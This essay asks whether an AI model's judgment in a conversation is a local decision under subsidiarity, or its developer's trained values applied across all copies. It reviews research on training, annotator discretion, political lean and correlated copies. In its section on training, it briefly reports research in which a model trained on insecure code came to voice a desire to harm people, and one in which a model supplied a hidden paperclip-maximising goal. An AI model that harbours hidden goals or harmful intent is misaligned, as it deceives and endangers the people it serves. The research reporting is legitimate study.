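# Is an AI model's judgment a local decision, or its developer's values applied everywhere?

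## What subsidiarity asks for, and the claim about model judgment

Subsidiarity is the principle that a decision belongs at the most local level able to make it well, with the burden of proof on whoever would move it up. It took its modern form in Catholic social teaching in 1931, and European Union member states wrote it into the treaty they signed in 1992. AI developers increasingly train their models to use judgment about the case at hand instead of following fixed rules, which looks like moving decisions down from the company to the individual conversation. The opposing claim is that this judgment consists of the developer's own values, which training instils once and every copy of the model applies everywhere.

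Suppose a parent in Sweden and a parent in Bangladesh ask the same AI assistant what to do about the same family dispute. A 19-year-old daughter wants to leave her course and move in with friends in another city, but her grandparents, who pay some of the fees, forbid it. The assistant's instructions don't cover disputes between generations. The two households may well differ in what the law allows, what a young woman living away from home can afford, and whose consent the family thinks it needs. The assistant will still give an answer that leans slightly toward either the daughter's independence or the grandparents' authority, and the question is who decides which way it leans.

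In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel asked a general version of this question: who has the right to make decisions about AI alignment (fitting an AI system's conduct to human values), and on what basis? He treated this as a separate difficulty from finding the right principles. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) argues that the relevant principles may vary with local customs and contexts, but also that developers' intentions and early design choices are key to the values a technology embodies. The two families may need different answers from a product that one company designed.

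### The principle and its sources

Pope Pius XI gave the classic statement of subsidiarity in *Quadragesimo Anno* (1931), an encyclical, or papal letter, on the reform of economic and social life. He argued that the old associations between the individual and the state had withered, leaving "virtually only individuals and the State", and that the state was overwhelmed by the burdens those associations used to carry. He conceded that changed conditions had put many things beyond the reach of small associations, but held that it is still an injustice, and a disturbance of right order, to assign to a higher association what a lower one can do. His reason was that social activity exists to help the members of society and should "never destroy and absorb them". He thought the state would also benefit, because letting subordinate groups handle lesser matters frees it for the work that only it can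 do.

European law turned the idea into a test. Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union applies it to the powers that the Union does not hold exclusively. According to the European Parliament's guide *The principle of subsidiarity*, the Union may use such a power only if the member states cannot sufficiently achieve the aim themselves and the Union can achieve it better because of the scale or effects of the action. The Union therefore may not act where the states already do the job well enough, even if it would do the job better.

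National parliaments have eight weeks to object that a draft EU law breaches subsidiarity. If the objections reach a third of the parliaments' votes, the institution behind the draft must review it, but can keep the text if it gives reasons. By the European Parliament's count, parliaments have triggered this "yellow card" procedure three times. The European Commission withdrew one proposal, on rights to collective action, in 2012, while denying that it breached subsidiarity. It kept the other two, on a European public prosecutor and on workers posted abroad. A 2021 working paper found that the Court of Justice had never struck down a measure for breaching subsidiarity. This may be because the Union's lawmakers seldom break the rule, but a presumption in favour of local decisions is weaker when central institutions judge whether it has been overcome.

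In *Subsidiarity* (2025), the political philosopher Andreas Follesdal looks for what the varying definitions of the principle share. He reads it as a rebuttable presumption in favour of the more local unit. That unit keeps its tasks and powers unless a more central one would achieve certain objectives more efficiently or effectively, and whoever wants to centralise has to make the argument. This test is easier for the central unit to meet than the treaty's, because it does not require the local unit to fall short. Follesdal compares the principle with other ways of allocating authority. A constitution could list who decides what, leave every unmentioned matter to the central authorities (a presumption in the other direction), or give each decision to everyone it affects.

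The presumption also appears outside Europe. Follesdal finds a version in the Confucian philosopher Mencius, who made the family responsible first for those unable to care for themselves, then the community, and the ruler only when both had failed. Family affairs are thus central to the tradition, but they also expose a weakness in it. Critics complain that subsidiarity supports unjust local powers, including the patriarchal family. Outsiders should leave the grandparents' ruling alone if the local unit is the household, but should perhaps protect the daughter from it if she is the local unit. Follesdal distinguishes conceptions that shield local units from interference from those that promote the interests of individual persons. He finds the second kind easier to justify, though he adds that they support subsidiarity less strongly. An assistant that advises either parent can hardly avoid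 favouring one reading of subsidiarity.

### Four aims that can come apart

People defend the presumption for several reasons. One is that local decisions can fit local conditions. Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli (2015), in *The Principle of Subsidiarity as a Constitutional Principle in the EU*, point out that people who share a geography, a culture or resources tend to have similar interests, so a unit of just those people can choose what suits them, while a central body might have to settle on an average. A related reason is local knowledge, which concerns what a decision-maker can find out rather than how the decision turns out. Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli argue that people affected by a change in similar ways are more likely to understand why it is needed and how much scope there is for it. Dividing up the agenda also spares everyone an overload of information.

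The argument from participation has a different basis. Da Silva and Weinstock, in *Subsidiarity as a Normative Political Concept*, cite the democratic concern that those most affected by a decision should have the most influence on it. Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli add that deliberating about common ends can build a community among those who take part, and that it lets a minority regard the resulting decisions as its own. Protection from domination, which doesn't require deliberation, is the security of knowing that an outside power may intervene in local affairs only for certain shared goals.

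A decision can serve some of these aims and fail others. A visiting doctor with good records may prescribe what a village needs without consulting anyone there, while the village council may consult everybody and still choose badly. Small units can also dominate their own members. Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli recall James Madison's warning, from the American constitutional debates of 1787, that majorities form and oppress more easily in small communities. So when someone calls a decision local, it matters which aim they have in mind. Better information can help a distant authority make decisions that fit local circumstances, but it doesn't by itself give the people affected a part in making them.

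Some philosophers would drop subsidiarity and argue directly from its aims. Da Silva and Weinstock describe the risk that the principle's guidance reduces to appeals to its underlying values. They also note that its presumption in favour of local units protects only those that can deal with the problem. Where few local bodies can show they are capable, authority tends to move upward, though the principle was meant to keep it local. An AI adviser that did better than most families and most local counsellors would start the same shift, even if no one had argued that families should lose the decision.

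### Technology firms as the highest level

Most of this literature is about systems with a state, or a union of states, at the top. Da Silva, in *Subsidiarity, States, and Intermediate Groups* (2025), distinguishes a constitutional approach, which uses subsidiarity to divide powers among levels of government, from an intermediary approach, which uses it to determine where an overarching authority must let groups such as churches, unions and universities run their own affairs. He argues that subsidiarity is more likely to contribute something distinct in the intermediary role. If subsidiarity applies to an AI company at all, the intermediary approach fits better, because the company is not a government. The question is then how far one large organisation may intervene in the affairs of families and associations whose authority never came from it.

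Pope Leo XIV applies the principle this way in paragraphs 68 to 72 of *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026). He restates that people should make decisions as close as possible to those involved, and holds that the highest level in the digital world is the large technology firms, not the state. If he is right, a company now has to justify settling centrally what a school, a family or a local business could settle for itself, just as a government had to justify taking a matter away from a town or a guild.

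Pius XI had already worried about this sort of private power. In the Vatican's 1931 letter, he described an "immense power" gathering in the hands of a few people, who often only managed other people's money but controlled credit so tightly that "no one can breathe against their will". He wanted to bring them under public authority. That remedy is harder to rely on in the digital world Leo describes, where firms hold the position Pius had given the state.

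*Do We Need Subsidiarity in Software?* (2025) argues for designing software so that control of digital spaces sits at "the lowest level possible and the highest level necessary". The levels it considers include communities, employers and interest groups that control their participants' data for the common benefit. One of its illustrations is a boss who empowers her employees by not micromanaging them. A developer that replaces a rulebook with the model's judgment can be compared to this boss, but whether the change empowers anybody depends on how far the model resembles the employee.

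### Discretion, and the layers that leave it

Discretion is the freedom to choose when rules and instructions do not settle a case. In *The Model of Rules*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1967) compared it to the hole in a doughnut, which exists only because of the ring around it. Anyone who speaks of discretion therefore has to specify which standards and whose authority surround it.

Dworkin distinguished weak from strong discretion. An official has weak discretion when he must use judgment to apply the standards that bind him. For example, a sergeant ordered to take his five most experienced men on patrol has to judge which men those are. Dworkin also called discretion weak when no higher official may review the decision, as when an umpire rules on whether the runner beat the ball. An official has strong discretion when the authority has set no standard for the decision, as when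 the sergeant may pick any five men. Others can still criticize his choice as stupid or careless, but not as disobedient.

The distinction mattered to Dworkin because he was arguing against the view that judges have strong discretion whenever the legal rules don't settle a case. He thought that principles, which are looser than rules and are weighed rather than applied all-or-nothing, still bind a judge in hard cases. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) applies the legal idea to AI. It finds discretion wherever principles conflict or give too little guidance, and it examines the discretion of annotators, the people or algorithms that label which of a model's outputs are better or safer. So by the time a parent types a question, others have already exercised a good deal of discretion over how the model tends to reply.

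Three parties shape each reply. The developer trains the model and writes a specification of how it should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. The operator is the business that builds a product on the model, such as a homework helper or a family-advice app, and gives the model standing instructions that the user generally does not see. The user is the person who talks to the model. The operator can adapt the product as far as the developer allows, and the user can ask for whatever the operator has not ruled out, though companies differ on who may override what.

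This already looks like a small federal order, running from the general to the particular, but none of its levels settles the parents' case. The parent has not told the assistant whose side to take, and the maker of the app never thought of the question. The specification supplies broad standards about helping people and avoiding harm. These leave the model at least weak discretion, and strong discretion if they favour neither the daughter nor the grandparents. Nobody reviews the reply before the parent reads it, so in practice the model's judgment also has some of the finality of an umpire's.

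When its instructions leave a case open, the model relies on its judgment, meaning the tendencies it acquired in training. One could argue that this judgment is a fourth level, and the most local one. The developer wrote its specification earlier, for everyone, and the operator knows its product but not the family. The model has the parent's own account when it answers. Leaving such cases to the model also spares the developer from trying to write a rule for every quarrel, which would be hopeless. Pius XI similarly wanted the state to give up the lesser matters that "dissipate its efforts".

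The comparison with the sergeant is imperfect because a model's judgment has a different source. When the lieutenant lets the sergeant pick any five men, the sergeant draws on years with them that the lieutenant has not had, so his judgment doesn't come from the lieutenant. A model's judgment comes largely from training by the same developer that gives it discretion. However much discretion the developer gives the model, the decision can therefore still be the developer's.

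### The claim in five steps

No single author makes the whole argument that follows from this. Its parts come from work on how developers train models, on what happens when many institutions share an algorithm, and on subsidiarity itself. Put together, they run:

1. One developer's training shapes the model's judgment.
2. Every copy of the model applies that judgment.
3. Differences between the model's verdicts therefore come from one decision function, the mapping from the situation a model sees to what it does.
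4. Subsidiarity needs decisions that fit local conditions and that those affected can make or correct.
5. So the model's judgment is not a local level of decision.

The model applies one decision function, *f*, to everything it sees in a conversation. If it sees *s*₁ in the Swedish conversation and *s*₂ in the Bangladeshi one, its replies are *f*(*s*₁) and *f*(*s*₂). These may differ greatly, but apart from chance variation, all of the difference comes from what the model saw. Had the parents gone to two local counsellors, the replies would have been *g*(*s*₁) and *h*(*s*₂), where *g* and *h* are different functions, each formed by the counsellor's own life in that place. Swapping the counsellors may well change the advice, but swapping copies of the model would not.

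The conclusion thus does not depend on the model giving everyone the same answer. A single function could respond to everything relevant about a family in Bangladesh, and its decisions would then fit that family. The argument would have to rest on the other requirement in the fourth step, that those affected can make the decision or correct it. A reply that suits the family perfectly still fails this requirement if nobody in the family, the town or the country helped form the judgment behind it and nobody there can change it. That failure matters little to somebody who values subsidiarity only for its results, but it is most of what matters to somebody who values it as protection from domination.

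If a model's judgment is really its developer's, then the developer decides any case the instructions don't cover, even though the decision seems to be made in the conversation. Every gap in the specification then gives the developer more power, as in Follesdal's example of a constitution that leaves unmentioned matters to the centre. The developer need not intend this. It could sincerely want to leave families to their own ways and still, by training one set of tendencies for all of them, settle in advance how doubtful cases tend to go.

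A unit can also be called a lower level without being one. In an extreme example from Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli, defenders of apartheid in South Africa drew on a Calvinist tradition of subsidiarity to justify separate "homelands" for the black population. The government had created the homelands itself while pretending to hand power down, and they held back the people inside them instead of supporting them. A chatbot is not morally comparable, but the case shows that we have to ask who made the lower level and whom it serves before crediting the centre with giving up power.

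One objection to the whole argument is that an assistant only advises, and no evidence about training or copies would remove that objection. Da Silva and Weinstock define subsidiarity as a principle about final decision-making authority, which includes the power not to have one's decision replaced by someone else's. The parent in Sweden keeps that power, because she can close the app and ring her sister. On this view, the most local level already has the decision, and the model, like a library book, is not a level of authority.

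The objection seems right for much ordinary use, and it limits what the five steps can establish. It is weaker where a model acts on someone's behalf, or where a school or an agency adopts the model's verdicts as its own. It also leaves out a part of the case for subsidiarity that does not depend on binding orders. Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli argue that individuals have an interest in controlling the social institutions that shape their values, goals, options and expectations. An adviser that a great many families consult could become such an institution without commanding anyone. How far it does so depends on how similar its answers are across homes and how often people follow them.

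The later sections test each step. They begin with training because the remaining steps depend on the claim that the developer's choices shape the model's judgment.

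## How training turns a developer's choices into a model's judgment

A developer trains a model in several stages, and different people make the decisions at each one. Following a small conflict through all the stages helps show what they decide. A friend has baked a cake that deserves one star out of five and asks how it tasted. The honest answer will hurt the friend, so being kind means misleading them.

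Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, put cases like this to language models, using a test that psychologists had designed for people. The model reads how many stars the speaker would really give and picks one of eight remarks. From many such choices the researchers estimated the weights *a*, *b* and *c* in a formula for what a remark is worth to the speaker:

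value = *a* × information + *b* × kindness + *c* × presentation

Information measures how well the remark lets the listener infer the true rating. Kindness is the rating the listener will end up believing. Presentation measures how well the remark shows the mix of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to be known for. People the psychologists asked to be both informative and kind tended to describe a terrible cake as something like "not amazing", which spares feelings without quite lying. How a model weighs these aims is a small part of its judgment, since the question doesn't determine which aim should take priority.

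### From raw text to a finished assistant

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer collects a vast body of text and trains the model to predict what comes next in it. The developer chooses the text, but the novelists, reviewers and forum users who wrote it had their own purposes. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, argues that models learn to predict such text by learning to simulate the people and characters in it. At this stage a model can continue a harsh restaurant review as readily as a letter of consolation, and it has no single answer about the cake.

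The developer's staff also write a specification, which will probably ask for both honesty and kindness. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) describes how one method, Constitutional AI, uses such a document. The developer first trains the model on replies that a model has revised to fit excerpts from the document. Later the developer uses the document instead of human ratings to decide which replies to reinforce. This leaves open what happens when the excerpts conflict. According to an Anthropic account quoted in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, the model drew one principle each time it revised a reply or compared two. It might apply the honesty principle to a remark about the cake one time and the kindness principle another time, and the balance between them would emerge from many such draws without anyone having written it down.

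The model next learns to imitate example answers, written by people or other models, from a collection the developer chooses. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found in *Value Drifts* that this choice strongly influences a model's values. They trained versions of four small open models on one of two popular collections and tracked their answers to 550 questions on contested topics. WildChat contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, while Alpaca contains machine-written tasks. On immigration, training on WildChat raised one model's probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points within the first tenth of the training. Training the same model on Alpaca barely changed that probability but raised its support for immigration by 15 points.

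The collections themselves leaned the same way. About 72% of the relevant WildChat answers were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive, though their compilers mainly wanted to teach models to follow instructions. Bhatia and colleagues link Alpaca's lean to a tendency for machine-written examples to be overly agreeable. They think WildChat's neutrality probably came from GPT-3.5. If so, a developer that trains on WildChat adopts some of OpenAI's choices as well as making its own.

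After that, annotators compare pairs of replies and mark the better one. The developer chooses the annotators and what to tell them. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* quotes Anthropic as saying it largely let its crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what is helpful or harmful, and notes that OpenAI chose its labellers partly by how far they agreed with its researchers. Another model can also compare the replies. In the cake example, the person or model settles the question by picking one remark, usually without recording why.

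Murthy and colleagues compared two sets of such comparisons. Models trained on UltraFeedback, a machine-made set that rewards truthfulness and following instructions, put more weight on information. Models trained on HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons from Anthropic that stresses harmlessness, put more weight on kindness. But neither set erased the difference between the starting models. Alibaba's Qwen put more weight on information than Meta's Llama, whichever data and method the researchers used.

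Murthy and colleagues attribute this persistence to the base model and its pretraining text. But their starting models had already been through their makers' instruction training, so the example answers may be just as responsible. Bhatia and colleagues did not study pretraining, so their work can't settle the question either. Both teams found that much is decided before anyone compares two replies. Standard comparisons changed little in Bhatia and colleagues' experiments, because the paired replies mostly took the same stance and differed in length or tone. When the researchers built pairs that took opposite stances, one common method raised support for immigration by 53 points. A developer can therefore use comparisons to change a model's values, but only if the paired replies contrast sharply.

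People cannot compare every reply, so many developers train a reward model, which predicts the annotators' choices and gives each reply a score. The usual formula sets the probability that annotators prefer reply 1 to reply 2 at σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the scores and σ is the logistic function. If seven annotators in ten prefer the kind remark to the frank one, the kind remark scores about 0.85 higher. The developer then trains the assistant to earn high scores, with a penalty of strength β for departing from its earlier behaviour. In theory, this multiplies the odds of the kind remark over the frank one by *e* raised to the power 0.85/β, which is nearly 5,000 when β is 0.1.

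A seven-to-three split among annotators could thus become a near-certain answer in the model, though in practice the effect can be much smaller. When Bhatia and colleagues trained a model this way on their sharply opposed pairs, its support for immigration moved by at most 2 points. They found that a weaker penalty allowed larger changes. The developer also sets this penalty, though few people outside the company would think of it as a choice about values.

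Developers also work on the assistant's character as a whole. Marks and colleagues suggest asking what sort of character would give each reply used in training. Rewarding the assistant for calling a one-star cake delicious may teach it about cakes, but also that it is the kind of assistant that lies to please people. Marks and colleagues describe Claude's constitution as partly an attempt to create a new model of how an AI assistant can be, which later training draws out. Anthropic has also trained models on stories in which AI systems behave admirably. In this work on character, the company's staff choose values about as directly as anyone does in the whole process.

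Training sets only the default balance, and the finished model still responds to instructions. Murthy and colleagues tested commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and found that asking a model to make someone feel good shifted it sharply toward kindness, more than the same request shifts people. The operator of a baking app for children could therefore get gentler reviews by asking for them.

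### Why developers leave cases to judgment

A developer could try to leave less to training by writing more rules. One rule might forbid false praise, and another might send every family quarrel to a counsellor. Anybody who reads such a rule can predict the reply and point out a breach. But the developer has to foresee the cases each rule will cover. The counsellor rule doesn't help a parent who has no access to one. A rule that always sides with an adult's choice might suit a daughter with her own income but leave another without a home or money for fees.

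*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* makes this point about law. Courts have to apply principles consistently while adjusting to each case, and the paper cites the judge Aharon Barak's view that even the rule of law needs some discretion. Principles such as honesty and kindness will conflict in some cases however carefully the developer words them. More specific principles would conflict less often but leave more cases uncovered.

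The persona selection model suggests a further reason, peculiar to AI, which is that training on a narrow behaviour can change how a model behaves elsewhere. Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which a model trained to write insecure code then expressed, in conversations unrelated to code, a desire to harm people. They argue that insecure code is evidence of a malicious or careless character, and that training strengthens whatever character fits the evidence. They apply the same reasoning to a rule against revealing an operator's instructions. A model can keep this rule by replying that it doesn't know the instructions or that it can't share them. Only the first reply is a lie, and training on it may make the assistant more willing to lie about other things. Developers therefore have a reason to care about more than outward compliance, though this doesn't show that rules are a mistake,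 since the second reply keeps the rule without lying.

Judgment makes a model less predictable. Nobody can work out from a specification what the model will say to the parent in Sweden, so the developer has to test it, and the tests will miss cases. Beltoft and colleagues describe the same tension in constitutions for AI, because one that is too fluid stops constraining anything, while one that is too rigid comes to misrepresent the society it was written for. They propose keeping the basic commitments fixed and leaving some other provisions open to interpretation. But an open provision helps only if the interpretation is good. When training has given the model something relevant to go on, its judgment fits a family better than a rule does, but otherwise the model may just be applying an unwritten rule.

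### Who decides when principles run out

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* offers a way to measure how much room principles leave for judgment. The method compares two replies to a question and records which one better follows each principle on a list. If at least one principle favours a reply and none favours the other, the principles are in consensus and the annotator has nothing left to decide. If two principles favour different replies, they conflict, and the annotator has to choose between them. If no principle favours either reply, the annotator can choose on any basis.

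The study applied this to HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, a similar dataset from Peking University. It used 21 principles and had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge which reply each principle favours. Principles conflicted in 15 to 20% of the pairs. The rest were cases of consensus or indifference.

Two of the study's measures matter most here. The first, which the study calls arbitrariness, is how often an annotator went against a consensus. The second is the share of principle pairs that a model ranked in the opposite order from the human annotators. The study ranked the principles for each annotator by recording which one won whenever two conflicted, much as chess ratings rank players. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of the pairs.

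| Who chose between the replies | Went against a consensus (HH / PKU) | Ranked principle pairs in the opposite order from people (HH / PKU) |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 29% / 14% | – |
| Reward model built on Llama 3 8B | 22% / 14% | 14% / 16% |
| Llama 3 8B after training with a reward model | 67% / 50% | 71% / 52% |
| Mistral 7B after training with a reward model | 9% / 60% | 44% / 48% |
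| DeepSeek-V3 | 16% / 8% | 53% / 16% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9% / 7% | 37% / 22% |

The reward model reproduced people's priorities fairly well, but the small assistant models that the researchers trained with reward models did not. Llama's priorities were about as far from the annotators' as they had been before that training (69% and 51%). The study tested the assistants by asking them which of two replies was better. A model may be worse at judging replies than at writing them, so the gap could be smaller in actual conversations.

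The high human figures are also hard to interpret, because the people who labelled these sets had never seen the 21 principles, which the researchers took from a separate project. An annotator who went against the consensus may have had a good reason that was not on the list. GPT-4o also had to use discretion to decide whether a reply was cruel. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) treats such departures as misreading or ignoring the written principles, and concludes that the principles enforced in practice can differ considerably from those on paper. That conclusion holds despite the doubts about the exact percentages.

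A broad principle therefore moves the decision to whoever supplies and weighs the training examples. In PKU-SafeRLHF, annotators marked which reply was better overall and which was safer. Their answers to the two questions produced opposite orders for about 32% of the principle pairs, so a developer can change which principles win just by changing the question.

Training also depends on the supply of examples. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) used the same method to sort existing comparisons by the value they illustrate, and built training sets of 4,000 pairs for each of 49 values. It dropped the other values on its list because public data contained too few examples of them. A developer could write one of the dropped values clearly into its specification and still have little to train on unless it paid for new examples.

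### Models and the views of their makers

If companies' choices shape their models, models from different companies should differ. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues looked for such differences in 19 models from eight countries. Asking a model directly about its politics tends to give unstable answers, so they asked each one to describe 3,991 political figures. In a new conversation, they showed the model its own description and asked it to rate, on a five-point scale, how favourable the writer probably was towards the figure. They also tagged the figures with political positions, such as support for or opposition to the European Union, to see which positions each model treated favourably.

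The models differed mostly as one would expect. American models answering in English were much more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese. Language also affected the answers, so comparisons within a single language show the developer's influence more clearly. Among American models answering in English, Google's Gemini was more favourable to figures associated with inclusion and sustainability, and xAI's Grok to those associated with national sovereignty. Among Chinese models answering in Chinese, Alibaba's was more favourable to the United States and Europe than Baidu's.

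These results show that models' values differ by company, but they explain much less about why. Comparing companies combines the effects of everything that distinguishes their models, including the pretraining text, the example answers, the annotators and model size. Buyl and colleagues say they did not try to identify causes because most companies disclose too little about how they build their models. They also did not measure the creators' views. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, said in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) that the models match common perceptions of those views. He added that the effects may be relatively small taken one at a time. Because each model rated its own descriptions, some of the difference may also come from how models read a text rather than how they write one.

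Bhatia and colleagues gave the same starting model different examples and got different stances, which supplies some of the missing causal evidence. Buyl and colleagues show that comparable differences exist among products that people use. Together, the studies make it likely that companies' decisions cause some of the differences, but they don't establish whether the companies wanted them.

### Values that nobody picked

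Developers can object that they never chose most of these values. According to Marks and colleagues, pretraining supplies a huge cast of characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, which comes with traits that nobody asked for. For example, Claude has explained the human craving for sugar by referring to "our ancestors". When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model filled in the goal of making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's later training encouraged that choice.

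They are unsure how much of a model's behaviour this account explains, and they expect that much longer training after pretraining could teach models more new things. Still, if they are even partly right, much of any model's judgment comes from the people who wrote the pretraining text.

*Amazing, They All Lean Left* (Neuman, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about politics. The researchers asked seven models from rival companies to rank five moral foundations, and all seven put care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity. They call the resulting liberal tilt an emergent property of training and deny that it comes from programmers' personal preferences. The agreement among competitors counts against the idea that each company chose its model's politics separately.

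But two of the four causes they propose are training decisions. Human raters, mostly following guidelines from Western organisations, tended to reward inclusive answers that avoided harm, and companies trained their models away from answers likely to cause a backlash. The researchers report that this later training generally increased the models' political lean. A company that only wanted to avoid controversy may therefore have increased that lean without intending to.

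Estimates of a model's political lean depend on how it is measured. Neuman and colleagues found no measurable lean in Gemini across a dozen standard political scales, but Buyl and colleagues had found it to be among the most progressive models they tested. The two teams used different versions of Gemini, and Neuman's team asked for opinions while Buyl's asked for descriptions. A developer could easily misjudge its own model's politics by relying on a single test.

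In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' preferences show up in their advice. They repeatedly asked five leading models to choose between pairs drawn from 72 possible recipients of donations. In separate conversations, they asked the models which of two recipients a user should give to. The rankings from the models' choices and from their advice matched closely, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98, though nobody had told the models to act on their preferences. The models also refused more often when the question involved recipients they ranked low.

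The two questions are similar, so some agreement is unsurprising. The pattern was also mixed or absent on reading tests and longer practical tasks. But advice is what the parents in Sweden and Bangladesh are asking for. Slama and colleagues say that developers may not know what preferences they have instilled. Their study did not test this, but nothing in the training stages guarantees that a developer finds out.

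The objection shows that a company can't simply write down its values and transfer them to a model. It is a weaker argument against holding the company responsible for the result. Developers have some control even over traits that come from pretraining. Marks and colleagues cite work by Tice and colleagues (2026), who added descriptions of well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining text and got better-behaved assistants. They also report that training a model on insecure code does not make it generally malicious if the user in each training example explicitly asks for insecure code. A developer that discovers an unwanted trait can often do something about it. If it knowingly releases the model with that trait, the trait is at least partly its choice.

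### One source or a deliberate choice

People often merge two claims about a model's values: that they have a single source, because they reach every user through one course of training that one company controls, and that the company deliberately chose them. The evidence for a single source is much stronger. Training on WildChat can make a model more neutral about immigration without anyone at the company having thought about immigration. Deliberate choice is easiest to establish where a developer has written a value into its specification and trained for it, but even then the model may weigh the value differently from the people who wrote it.

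"Source" also needs some qualification. The training material comes from millions of writers, from annotators and sometimes from a rival's model, but one developer controls what goes into the training and whether to release the model. Calling the result "the developer's own values" therefore says too much. It is more accurate to say that the developer's training settles which values the model applies, which is all that step 1 of the argument, that one developer's training shapes the model's judgment, requires.

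The distinction still affects what people can do about a value they object to. Critics can ask a company to publish and defend a value it chose, but a published specification will not reveal one the model picked up from the example answers. Such a value may also be harder to justify as a central decision, because nobody at the centre weighed it. How the model's default came about makes little difference to the two families. Either way, they can tell the assistant what they want in their own conversation, but only the developer can retrain the model.

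## Why copies of one model are not separate decision-makers

When the parents in Sweden and Bangladesh open the same assistant, they probably reach two copies of one model running on different machines. The copies have the same weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and don't change during a conversation. In this sense, step 2 of the argument, that every copy applies the same judgment, is a fact about how companies run their products. It is harder to say whether anything else about the copies could make them count as separate decision-makers, as two counsellors would.

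Two conversations with the same model can differ only because of chance or their inputs, which may include notes the product has kept from earlier conversations. The model gives a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, and this repeats until the reply is complete. Given the same input *s* and the same random draws *u*, every copy produces the same reply, *f*(*s*, *u*).

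### What random sampling adds

Suppose the Swedish parent asks twice, and the assistant sides with the daughter the first time and the grandparents the second. Both replies came from one set of probabilities, like two rolls of the same loaded die, so they don't count as two opinions. If the parent asked a thousand times, they would learn the model's odds very precisely, but they still wouldn't know what an adviser with different odds would think.

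A model usually gives the same verdict when asked the same moral question again. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave models from five developers 100 moral scenarios, three times each, with and without extended reasoning. In each of the ten set-ups, the yes-or-no verdict changed between runs on at most 7 scenarios. Three of the models ran at temperature zero, a setting that removes most of the randomness, so verdicts may vary somewhat more in everyday use.

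Open-ended requests leave more room for variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 such requests from real conversations, had each model they tested answer every request 50 times, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. A model's answers to the same request averaged more than 0.8 in 79% of cases.

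In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that randomly paired answers are the wrong comparison, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format. They found that 20 to 32% of pairs that answered the same request with genuinely different ideas also scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains after this correction. Neither team measured how much people would repeat one another on the same requests.

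A model can also show less variety than the text it learned from. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that writes only positive reviews of books with a mixed reception. This is consistent with reward training, which can in theory turn a seven-to-three split among annotators into a near-certain answer. Random sampling cannot restore a view that training has given almost no probability.

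### How much a million copies count for

If nine doctors independently reach the same diagnosis, it is probably right. If all nine relied on the same faulty scan, their agreement is worth little more than one opinion. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures this in panels of AI models with a formula from survey statistics:

effective number of judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

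Here *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. If each judge's error has variance σ², the average of *n* independent errors has variance σ²/*n*. When every pair of errors has correlation *r*, the variance of the average is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The effective number is the number of independent judges whose average error would have this same variance.

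If the correlation *r* between judges is 0, a million judges count as a million independent ones. If *r* is 0.1, they count as about 10, and if *r* is 0.5, as about 2. As the number of judges grows, the effective number approaches a ceiling of 1/*r*. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same ceiling for panels of AI judges. After the first few judges, adding more achieves almost nothing unless they make different mistakes.

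Copies that always gave the same answer would have an *r* of 1 and count as one judge. Random sampling lowers *r* but doesn't help much. Suppose a model picks the wrong answer 90% of the time on half of all questions, and 10% of the time on the other half. Across all the questions, the errors of two copies have a correlation of 0.64, so a million copies count as about 1.6 judges. A majority vote among them would still be wrong on half of the questions, with about 90% of the copies agreeing each time.

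The formula assumes that the judges are equally prone to error and that every pair is equally correlated, so an average can hide a group of cases on which all the judges fail together. It also assumes that they are judging the same question and that it has a right answer. The parents' question may not have one, and each family usually asks about its own quarrel and gets a single reply. The formula measures how much information many judges provide together, and doesn't by itself show who holds authority over a decision. But the same arithmetic applies to leanings. Independent leanings mostly cancel across a population, while a shared leaning remains however many advisers there are.

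### How officials' discretion moved to designers

Public administration went through a related change decades before language models. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky studied teachers, police officers, social workers and others who deal directly with the public and have substantial discretion. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) quotes his view that policy is "actually made in the crowded offices and daily encounters of street-level workers". The legislature writes a general rule, but an official must decide whether a particular applicant could find a job or whether particular parents are really unwilling to pay.

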